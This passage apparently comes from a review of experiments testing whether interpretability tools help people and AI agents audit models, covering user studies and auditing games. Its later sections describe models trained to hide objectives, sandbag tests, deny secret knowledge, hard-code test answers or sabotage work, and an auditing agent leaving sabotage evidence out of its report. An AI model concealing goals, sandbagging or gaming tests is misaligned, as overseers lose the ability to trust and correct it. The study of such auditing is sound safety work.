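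Experimenters need far fewer specialists if they randomise tasks instead of people, as METR did with its 16 programmers, although several tasks done by one person are less informative than the same number done by different people. Experimenters can also record how long auditors took or how many faults they found, which gives more information than a pass or fail. The shortage of specialists rules out large versions of the simplest design, but studies with twenty or thirty people doing several tasks each are still feasible.

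Studies that can use laypeople don't face this shortage of participants. Lincroft and colleagues paid their participants $12 each for a session of about an hour. At that rate, the required 194 people would cost $2,328, not counting recruitment fees or the researchers' time. Diallo and colleagues had nearly that many participants, 190, who only had to read and rate text.

Laypeople may not be able to stand in for specialists. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation interpretability researchers find clear may be opaque to experts in another field, and vice versa. If an experiment with laypeople found no benefit from a tool meant for professional auditors, the tool's developers could reasonably object that the participants weren't its intended users.

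### Large human trials elsewhere in AI safety

Research on AI misuse offers a test of whether cost is the main obstacle. Researchers in that field have used laboratory studies to examine whether AI could give untrained people the practical skills to make biological weapons. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. An interpretability study with that many participants, split into two equal groups, would have about a 70% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. That is slightly below the conventional standard but far higher than in most interpretability studies.

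A smaller study shows what such trials involve. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five to use the internet alone. Over about three days, participants had to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a protein, and prepare a sample so that a mass spectrometer could confirm the result. Before the work began, the researchers needed approval from an ethics board and the participants needed safety training. Observers stayed with the participants in the laboratory.

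Researchers can organise three days of supervised bacterial work, so the expense of human trials in general can't explain why interpretability has so few. An interpretability experiment needs computers, participants and some software. Part of the difference may be motivation, since interpretability researchers can publish without knowing whether their tools help anyone. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the size of any uplift as a biosecurity matter, and they wanted to measure it in practice instead of inferring it from what a model can describe.

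Interpretability studies still face a shortage of specialists, which the biology trials avoid. Those trials recruit novices because the danger being studied is that novices will become capable, and almost anyone can type a question into a chatbot. Oversight is more likely to be the job of trained auditors, and interpretability tools take time to learn. How much this matters depends on how long the training takes. If a week were enough to turn a programmer into a competent user, experimenters could budget for that week much as the biologists budgeted for laboratory time. If it took a year, they would have to compete for the few people who already have the skills.

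Romero-Severson and colleagues also question whether studies of this kind should aim for statistical power. They think people and settings vary too much, and that researchers learn more by recording in detail what happens at each stage. In their own study, three of the five people with AI finished the whole procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Ten people are therefore too few to show with any confidence that a tool helps, although observing them in detail can show how it might.

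They recommend splitting a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the pilot, nearly everyone inserted the DNA on the first day, and most of the failures came on the second, when participants had to grow the bacteria and trigger protein production. This approach would suit interpretability well. An audit of a model could separately score noticing odd behaviour, tracing it to a cause and confirming the cause with an intervention. An auditor who missed the odd behaviour could receive a description of it and carry on, so even a study with a few specialists would produce data on every stage.

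## Experiments that gave interpretability tools to other people

Despite these obstacles, several teams have given interpretability tools, or their output, to people who did not build them. They measured four kinds of outcome. The first is usability, or whether people can use a tool and like it. The second is perceptibility, or whether they notice its effect on a model's output. The third is learning, or whether they know more afterwards, either about one part of a model or about how models work in general. The fourth is better decisions, or whether people with a tool find more faults in a model, or judge it more accurately, than people without one. Oversight depends most on this fourth outcome. Success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on another. People may enjoy a tool that teaches them nothing, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants learned to predict a model without becoming better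 at using its advice.

### Predicting what activates a neuron

The earliest of these experiments concern image models. A feature visualisation is a computer-generated image like the ones that strongly excited Olah's curve detectors. Such images had become popular in case studies, but earlier experiments with people had only tested explanations of a model's final decisions. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people understand the middle of a network, using InceptionV1, as Olah and colleagues had.

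Each question was about one detector, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. Participants saw reference images that excited the detector strongly on one side of the screen, and images that excited it very little on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one that excited the detector strongly and one that did not. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought excited it strongly, rated their confidence, and then learned whether they were right. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

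The first experiment had ten participants and three conditions: feature visualisations as reference images, ordinary photographs that excited the detector, and no reference images. Participants scored close to 50% with no reference images, 82% with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with feature visualisations.

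Feature visualisations improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points over no images, which would have looked like a clear success if Borowski and colleagues had made only that comparison. They had also included the photographs as a simple baseline, and were surprised when these did better, with an error rate of 8% against 18% for the visualisations. The photographs are a simpler way of showing what a detector responds to, but they are not a black-box alternative, because choosing them requires access to the detector's activations.

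One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network behaves on natural inputs. This is a good answer if the goal is to learn how a model will treat images in ordinary use, but a weaker one if the goal is to find a rare trigger that appears in no existing collection of photographs, since a synthetic image might reveal it.

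The team also tested the common worry that researchers show only their best examples in case studies. Participants did slightly better on detectors that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, this is only mild reassurance. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew this type of network. If that held for other tasks, experimenters could avoid the shortage of specialists. But these participants only matched images and did not have to operate a tool or decide what to investigate.

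Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by choosing test photographs from the extremes of each detector's range, so the scores are probably close to the best people could achieve with these images. Participants' opinions on how intuitive the feature visualisations seemed varied widely and were neutral on average. The visualisations had nonetheless helped people answer correctly, so self-reports alone would have understated their value here.

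In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and other members of the group tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph a neuron responds to, a harder task than picking the right photograph. They covered different patches of a photograph and asked people which patch affected the neuron's response more. People were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with feature visualisations, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs. Photographs no longer helped more than feature visualisations, and no type of image helped much.

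In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and two colleagues used the matching task, which began as a test of one visualisation method, to compare nine networks. They found that newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

Casper and colleagues came closer to oversight in another 2023 paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve triggers in an image classifier, each of which made it give a wrong answer. They then showed people images that various tools had synthesised from the network and asked them to pick the trigger from a list. Some tools helped people much more than others. The participants did not run the tools themselves, but the researchers could score their answers against the planted triggers. Auditing games apply the same principle to language models.

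### Usability ratings for a feature browser

Sparse autoencoders give researchers far more features than they can look through. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders that cover 26 layers of a small language model, with 16,384 features per layer, or about 426,000 in total. Another language model wrote the feature labels, which can be wrong or incomplete.

ConceptViz is a visual interface for finding features that match a concept. A user types a word such as "plant", chooses a layer and browses a map of that layer's features. The user can then test a feature by checking whether it activates on new text or by using it to steer the model. In one demonstration, an expert found a feature labeled as related to plants and discovered that it also activated strongly on a passage in which "plant" meant a factory.

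Twelve computer science students tried the system. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33, for ease of learning, to 4.67, for the tool's workflow and for willingness to use it again.

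These are good usability scores from people who already knew something about SAEs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might find the system harder, and that the guided tasks may not reflect the complexity of real research. The ratings also do not show whether ConceptViz helps people find the right feature. All twelve students used it, and the published results consist of their ratings and interview comments. The students gave an average rating of 4.42 to the statement that the tool helped them verify the match between features and concepts, but a student whose matches were wrong could have agreed just as strongly.

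The search for a negative-emotions feature could have provided an objective outcome. The team could have randomly assigned half the students to Neuronpedia, the public feature browser that supplied the labels, and given both groups the same time limit. It could then have measured how well each student's chosen feature distinguished new passages that expressed negative emotions from new passages that didn't. With only six people per group, the experiment would have detected only a large difference, but it would have measured how well the tool serves its purpose of helping people find features.

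### Noticing the effect of steering

The recent study with the most participants is about whether people can perceive the effects of steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate the emotions in text from a steered model.

To find a direction for disgust, the team ran labelled Reddit comments through a version of the language model Llama 3 and averaged the activations for each emotion. They subtracted the average for the other emotions from the average for disgust, which left a direction *v* at each layer. While the model wrote, they changed its activation *a* at every layer:

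â = *a* + λ*v*

Here λ is the steering strength. The team used eight values from 0 to 0.35 and went no higher because stronger steering often made the text incoherent.

They did this for six emotions and 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. Each participant was randomly assigned one prompt and rated all 48 of its texts in random order, scoring each text from 0 to 7 for comprehensibility and for the intensity of each of the six emotions. The texts with λ = 0 were what the model wrote without steering.

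| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. Joy peaked at 4.63 at λ = 0.30, then fell as the steering got stronger. Stronger steering also made the text harder to understand, and Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate λ of about 0.15.

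The paper's abstract reports that moderate steering had its strongest effects on disgust (0.616) and fear (0.540), but these effect sizes are easy to misread. They are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Both are for the effect of the target emotion, not the strength of the steering. The disgust figure, for example, comes from comparing the disgust ratings of texts steered towards different emotions, averaged over all eight strengths. The figures for strength alone are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear.

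Those figures don't isolate the effect of steering towards disgust either, because they average over texts steered towards joy and other emotions, where there is no reason to expect more disgust. If turning up the disgust direction specifically makes text sound more disgusted, the effect should appear in the interaction between emotion and strength, which is 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear. These figures are smaller than those in the abstract, but the raw ratings still leave little doubt that readers saw a difference.

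The experiment also shows why it can be worth asking people. Steering towards anger raised an automatic emotion classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its disgust score rose to just above 0.5. Human readers did see more anger, so a team that relied on the classifier would have concluded that the steering hardly worked when it had.

The experiment did not test whether people can use steering well, which is different from seeing that it has changed a text. The raters also did not see text from a model that had simply been asked to sound disgusted. Diallo and colleagues argue that steering offers finer control than prompting, and a prompted version would have been a natural comparison for testing that claim.

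### Debugging an image model with steering

Labarta and colleagues had eight specialists use interpretability tools themselves to work on two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The first was that text in an image could mislead the model. It classified a banana as a zebra, for example, when the image contained the word "zebra". The second was gender bias. When a woman replaced a man in a picture of a doctor, for example, the model's answer shifted towards "nurse".

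For each image, participants saw the correct label, the model's answer and a ranked list of the SAE features that contributed to that answer. They worked with this list until they began to form a hypothesis or stopped making progress. The researchers then gave them sliders that changed a feature's activation from *a* to *a*(1 + *m*). Setting *m* to −1 switched the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubled its activation.

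All eight participants corrected the model's answers in both tasks, needing an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and most found the second easier. But participants could correct an answer without understanding the fault, because the correct label was on the screen and they could keep moving sliders until the model's answer matched it. One participant fixed the first task on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the feature responsible.

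The researchers acknowledge that they cannot credit steering with the changes in people's reasoning, because it always came second. The corrections have no baseline either, because nobody could change an answer in the first phase. Reversing the order for half the participants would not fully solve the problem, since someone who has already used the sliders to find a fault cannot then look for it afresh without them. A better design would randomly give some people the sliders and others more time with the list, then have everyone predict the model's answers on new images.

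There was also a ceiling effect, and an experiment in which everyone succeeds cannot show that one tool is better than another. Both faults had visible causes, so an overseer without access to the model's internals could have tested the first by covering the written word. One participant asked for a problem they couldn't have solved on their own.

The study is more useful as a record of how people approach steering. Seven of the eight participants tried switching off suspicious features, and only two tried boosting helpful ones. Labarta and colleagues think the interface may have encouraged switching features off by ranking them according to how much they contributed to the wrong answer. Only one participant understood that the slider multiplied a feature's activation, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights. A later experiment would need to correct this misunderstanding when training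 participants, or it could measure confusion about the controls.

Participants also gave different reasons for trusting the explanations once they had the sliders. Before, the two who expressed strong trust said the explanations looked plausible and consistent. Afterwards, six cited how the model had responded to their changes. Testing an explanation is a better basis for trust than finding it plausible, but the study did not measure whether people trusted correct explanations more than incorrect ones. Three participants noted that a correction that works on one image may not work on others.

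### Teaching novices with PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one tool, which avoided the problem of order. After exclusions, 32 people had used PatchLens and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens group answered an average of 7.44 of the thirteen questions correctly, and the Transformer Explainer group averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.22 questions runs from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The result is compatible with a large advantage for Transformer Explainer or with no difference, but a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question is unlikely.

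The smallest difference that a trial like this can detect with 80% power is approximately:

*d* = 2.8 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier calculation. The trial's detectable difference of about 2.2 questions implies a standard deviation of about 3.1. With scores that varied this much, a trial would need roughly 100 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 1.22 questions.

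The estimate also depends on which questions and participants are included. It falls to 0.91 questions out of twelve without the question that mentioned "weights", and to 0.54 out of thirteen when the team restores six excluded participants. It had excluded them for reasons such as repeatedly changing their answers to pass the screening. Transformer Explainer is ahead in every version, but the intervals all include zero.

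The PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5), although it had answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). The difference in ratings could easily be due to chance, but if the team had relied on self-ratings, PatchLens would have seemed at least as effective for teaching.

Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison, because an earlier evaluation had found that its users understood more than people who read blog posts or watched videos. But every group in the trial used a tool, so the results cannot show how much either tool taught. Most participants already used generative AI several times a week and might have known some of the answers, but the team did not test them beforehand. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues that shows why this matters. It tested interactive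 teaching material about language models, and scores on that topic fell in every group, including one that received no tutorial.

The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The PatchLens users wrote 78 such prompts in total, many of them adapted from questions in the tutorial. For example, one participant took a lesson's prompt about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier and rewrote it to be about a favourite kind of pet.

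PatchLens and its tutorial together led novices to experiment more, which might matter for oversight, since auditors have to invent tests as well as follow instructions. But access to the model's internals may not have been the cause, because the tools encouraged different behaviour. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest that learners try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a working example, and nine of its users never ran a prompt. The researchers also counted the prompts but did not score whether they revealed anything about the model.

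PatchLens users reported slightly less mental effort than users of the other tool, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. The differences in usability, enjoyment and ease of following the explanations were too uncertain to show which tool was better.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

A model that is better than people at a task may contain knowledge that experts could use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, an AI system that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from it and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions, and all got better at solving positions of this kind.

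Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a page of course notes on interpretability, describes how the team selected the concepts. Each concept corresponded to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. The team kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games, so the concepts were more likely to be teachable and new to the grandmasters.

The course notes call this a controlled study, but they describe a test, a period of learning and a second test, with no separate comparison group. The grandmasters could have improved because they learned the concepts, because they had warmed up or become used to AlphaZero's style of play, or because the second test had easier positions. All four improved, but that doesn't show why, since any of these could have affected everyone.

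A fairer comparison would use positions from AlphaZero's play that the team had chosen without the extracted concepts. If grandmasters learned as much from those, the benefit would have come from studying a very strong player rather than from the interpretability method. With so few participants, the team could randomise concepts instead of people. Each grandmaster would study a random half of the concepts and then be tested on all of them, so practice and familiarity would affect both halves.

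Although the study had no comparison group, it has two strengths that are rare in this literature. Its participants were experts working in their own field, and it measured their performance on chess problems instead of their opinion of the method. But the grandmasters were learning to play chess better, so the study doesn't show whether an interpretability tool would help them judge when AlphaZero had made a mistake.

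### How the designs compare

Of the six studies in the table, only the PatchLens trial randomly assigned people to different tools. In Borowski's first experiment, every participant worked in every condition, so this wasn't necessary. None of the six measured whether people with a tool made better decisions about a model than people without one.

| Study | Participants | Random assignment to a tool | No-tool condition | Objective outcome | What it measured |
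|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | 10 and 23 | No, the same people saw each type of image | Yes, in the first experiment | Yes, correct predictions | Learning what activates a detector |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | No | No | No, ratings and interviews | Usability |
| Diallo and colleagues | 190 | No, participants used no tool | Unsteered text only | No, ratings of text | Perceptibility |
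| Labarta and colleagues | 8 | No | A phase without steering, always first | Partly, corrected answers but only with steering | Reasoning, trust and use of the controls |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 | Yes | No, the other group had a different tool | Yes, quiz scores | Learning how language models work, and usability |
| Schut and colleagues | 4 | No | Earlier scores only | Yes, chess positions solved | Learning chess concepts |

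## Auditing games with human teams and with AI auditors

Auditing games come closer than those six studies to the decisions that oversight depends on, because auditors have to work out what is wrong with a model.

In an auditing game, the organisers first train a model to behave badly in some specific way, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring one country's interests. They check that the training worked, and usually train the model further so that direct questions don't reveal the behaviour. They then give auditors, who don't know what the behaviour is, a time limit and a fixed level of access to the model. Black-box access lets auditors send the model text and read its replies. White-box access adds the weights and activations, which interpretability tools need. At the end, the auditors say what they think the behaviour is, and a referee checks their answer.

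Planting a behaviour in the model gives an auditing game a known correct answer. But the game can measure how much an interpretability tool helps only if it also has a comparison group with the same access except for the tool. Neither of the two best-documented games with human teams had such a group.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Later games mostly follow the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, an automatic scorer whose flaws the language model can learn to exploit. Marks's team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

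The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. Between them they used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model.

The result isn't clear evidence for interpretability, because the game can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the training data. That data included documents about the flaws of reward models, and a team could find those documents with an ordinary text search. A fairer test would have given some teams the weights and the data, and others only the data.

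Four teams is also a very small sample. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the text-only team. The organisers did not assign people to levels of access at random, either.

Every team was also auditing a model that had something wrong with it. In a real audit the model may be fine, and an auditor who flags every model is useless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless models in its game.

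### A game with harmless decoys

Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do, for example by deliberately scoring badly on a test. In Taylor and colleagues' game at the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to tell which models were sandbagging.

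To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each real sandbagger and at 50% or less for each harmless model. The referee also had to find the team's evidence clear.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five harmless.

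The interpretability evidence was mixed, as probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to judge how far to trust them. Taylor and colleagues point out that results from a single blue team can't support statistical conclusions. As in Labarta's steering study, the same people also received more access in a fixed order, so the 160 hours they had already spent on the models might explain any improvement.

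### AI auditors and secret knowledge

People can't play the same auditing game again once they have learned the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give this and the shortage of available auditors as reasons for using AI agents. An agent can start the same audit from scratch as often as the researchers like. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

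Repetition also makes comparison conditions easy to add. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an instruction it received in encoded form, and the third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A small language model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret from a single exchange, sometimes with a tool's output and sometimes without.

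In ordinary conversations, the auditor did better in most settings with output from the logit lens or an SAE. Cywiński and colleagues then ran the same tools on the original models, which had not been taught a secret, to produce placebo explanations. These gave the auditor no benefit, except a slight one for the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The gain with the real output therefore came from its content.

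Black-box methods still worked best when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The best of them was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model is less likely to refuse when its reply already begins "My secret is:". Prefilling and a related method, having the model write the user's side of the conversation, succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and for encoded instructions, but almost nothing worked for the secret word.

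The way the organisers plant a secret can also make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier draft, Cywiński's team trained the secret-word and gender models only on material related to the secret. This filled the models' activations with traces of the secret, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. The team corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

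### AuditBench and the gap between tool and agent

AuditBench deliberately varies how behaviours are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method, which made 56 models in all. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any was right.

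The team ran 16 audits for each model and each of 13 tool configurations, or more than 11,000 audits.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
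| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools helped the agent on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. On these targets, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The rate stayed at about 34% when the target had learned from example conversations instead. On targets with the tougher training, white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

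A researcher could still have written an impressive case study about SAEs from these results. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits without extra tools, in eight with an SAE, and in 15 with prefilling using a helper model. The SAE did lead the agent to the answer in those eight audits, through features that pointed to AI governance, but prefilling was the better choice.

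The team also tested each tool outside a full audit by giving a batch of its output to the model that powered the agent and asking for ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the full audits. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the target continue plain text, it never did. Other tools distracted it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking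 general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool's score on its own therefore can't stand in for its uplift, even when the user is an AI.

The percentages are not a clean comparison of black-box and white-box tools. Without a helper model, the three winning black-box methods did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their advantage came from the helper. The agent could also give the helper a hint about what to test next. The tools based on SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) returned results only for 50 prompts that the researchers had picked in advance. The agent couldn't use those tools to examine the target's activations during its own experiments, so it couldn't look, form a guess and look again as Olah's team had.

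All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so unlike Taylor's game, it doesn't measure false alarms. An agent with ten guesses can also succeed with nine wrong ones, but a safety team that received those guesses would have to investigate all ten.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. Narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that are active for no apparent reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted a test based on behaviour that arose naturally.

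Researchers had a language model read responses to real users' prompts and pick out surprising ones. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain it. When an investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the familiar names had caused most of the errors.

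Experiments like this supply questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. The change counted as having an effect if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it shifted it by no more than 15. This is counterfactual simulation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, with an AI instead of a human participant.

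Some predictors could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of two target models or for predictors from three companies. The team also had another AI model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, and still found no improvement.

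The predictors did read the tools' output, and it sometimes helped them, but it misled them or left out the relevant fact often enough to cancel the gain. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause outright for only 0.6% of the claims where the change had a real effect.

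Karvonen and colleagues contrast this null result with the "clear uplift" that such tools gave in earlier auditing games. That description fits Cywiński's results better than those of AuditBench, where the benefit was small and limited to some targets. The game with four human teams did not measure uplift. Still, the contrast suggests that even the modest gains in AuditBench may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, do not clearly help AI agents do interpretability work.

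Karvonen's team sets out the test's limits. Predicting the result of a change has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the model could make the change and see what happens. The predictors also couldn't steer the model or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The findings therefore apply only to tools that read activations, and only to behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt. Researchers most want interpretability for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested.

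Defenders of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, and guessing a cause is easier afterwards than during an investigation, but case studies rarely include even a simple check like this of whether the tool was needed.

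### Shuffled evidence

Auditors also have to notice when a tool's output is irrelevant. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with an AI auditor that wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. The auditor was a seven-billion-parameter language model, and it received each passage with one of ten evidence packages. Some packages contained notes on the text. Others contained SAE features, logit lens results and similar records of how a second model had processed the passage. A shuffled package had the same format as these records but came from a different passage.

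The auditor cited irrelevant evidence almost as readily as relevant evidence. Its reports contained an average of 10.13 citations with real internal evidence and 9.65 with shuffled evidence. It cited an especially large share of the available SAE labels, 93% when they were real and 96% when they were shuffled.

Five human reviewers wrote their own briefs on the passages and then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

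| Evidence given to the AI auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful but hardly changed their correctness. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on the notes. Yoo warns that this might be because the combined package was much larger, with about 23 items instead of three.

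The shuffled reports were often hard to recognise as faulty. Thirty-nine of the 60 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The auditor could still read the passage, so it reached sensible conclusions and then added irrelevant citations. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that their evidence was weak.

The task gave interpretability little chance to help, because the records described a model's processing and the reports were about policy. A stronger auditor might also have spotted the mismatch. Still, the shuffled package takes the least effort of any safeguard in these studies, and experimenters could use it as easily with people as with an AI.

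### When an agent's uplift predicts a person's

Some researchers expect AI systems to become the main users of interpretability tools. If that happens, how much a tool helps an AI agent will matter even if the tool doesn't help people. But results from agents support a claim about human oversight only if there is some reason to think that people would benefit too.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, work out when an AI stand-in will rank explanations in the same order as people do. Their reasoning also applies to a comparison between having a tool and not having it. Let ε be the amount by which the agent's average score exceeds the average score of people in the same condition. Then:

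agent's uplift = people's uplift + ε(with tool) − ε(without tool)

The agent's uplift is sure to have the same sign as people's uplift if the two ε values differ by less than the size of people's uplift. So the agent can be much better or much worse than people at auditing, as long as its lead or deficit is about the same with the tool as without it.

Suppose a tool raises people's success rate from 40% to 60%. If the same tool raises an AI agent's rate from 55% to 70%, the agent's 15-point gain is a fair guide to people's 20-point gain. But another agent might score 75% without the tool and 72% with it, and researchers who tested only that agent would conclude that the tool was slightly harmful.

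Reading speed could produce such a gap. An agent can read thousands of replies, so it may gain little from a tool that shows where to look, while a person with only an afternoon might gain a lot. A tool with long, noisy output could help the agent more. But reading more doesn't guarantee better judgement. In a game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an agent produced about 2,100 transcripts while auditing five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage the company's work. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. The game tested no interpretability tools and had only one human auditor, but it shows that an agent can collect evidence of sabotage and still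 leave it out of its overall report.

A tool can't help much if its user already knows what it would reveal. When Kenny and colleagues adapted a text classification task from a human study, the AI models did so well unaided that explanations could hardly improve their performance. Opus's guesses about the four published cases raise the possibility that the same is true of interpretability tools. A tool that tells Opus nothing new might still help a person who wouldn't have thought of the answer. But a specialist who knows how a model was trained might be able to use a hint that means nothing to an agent.

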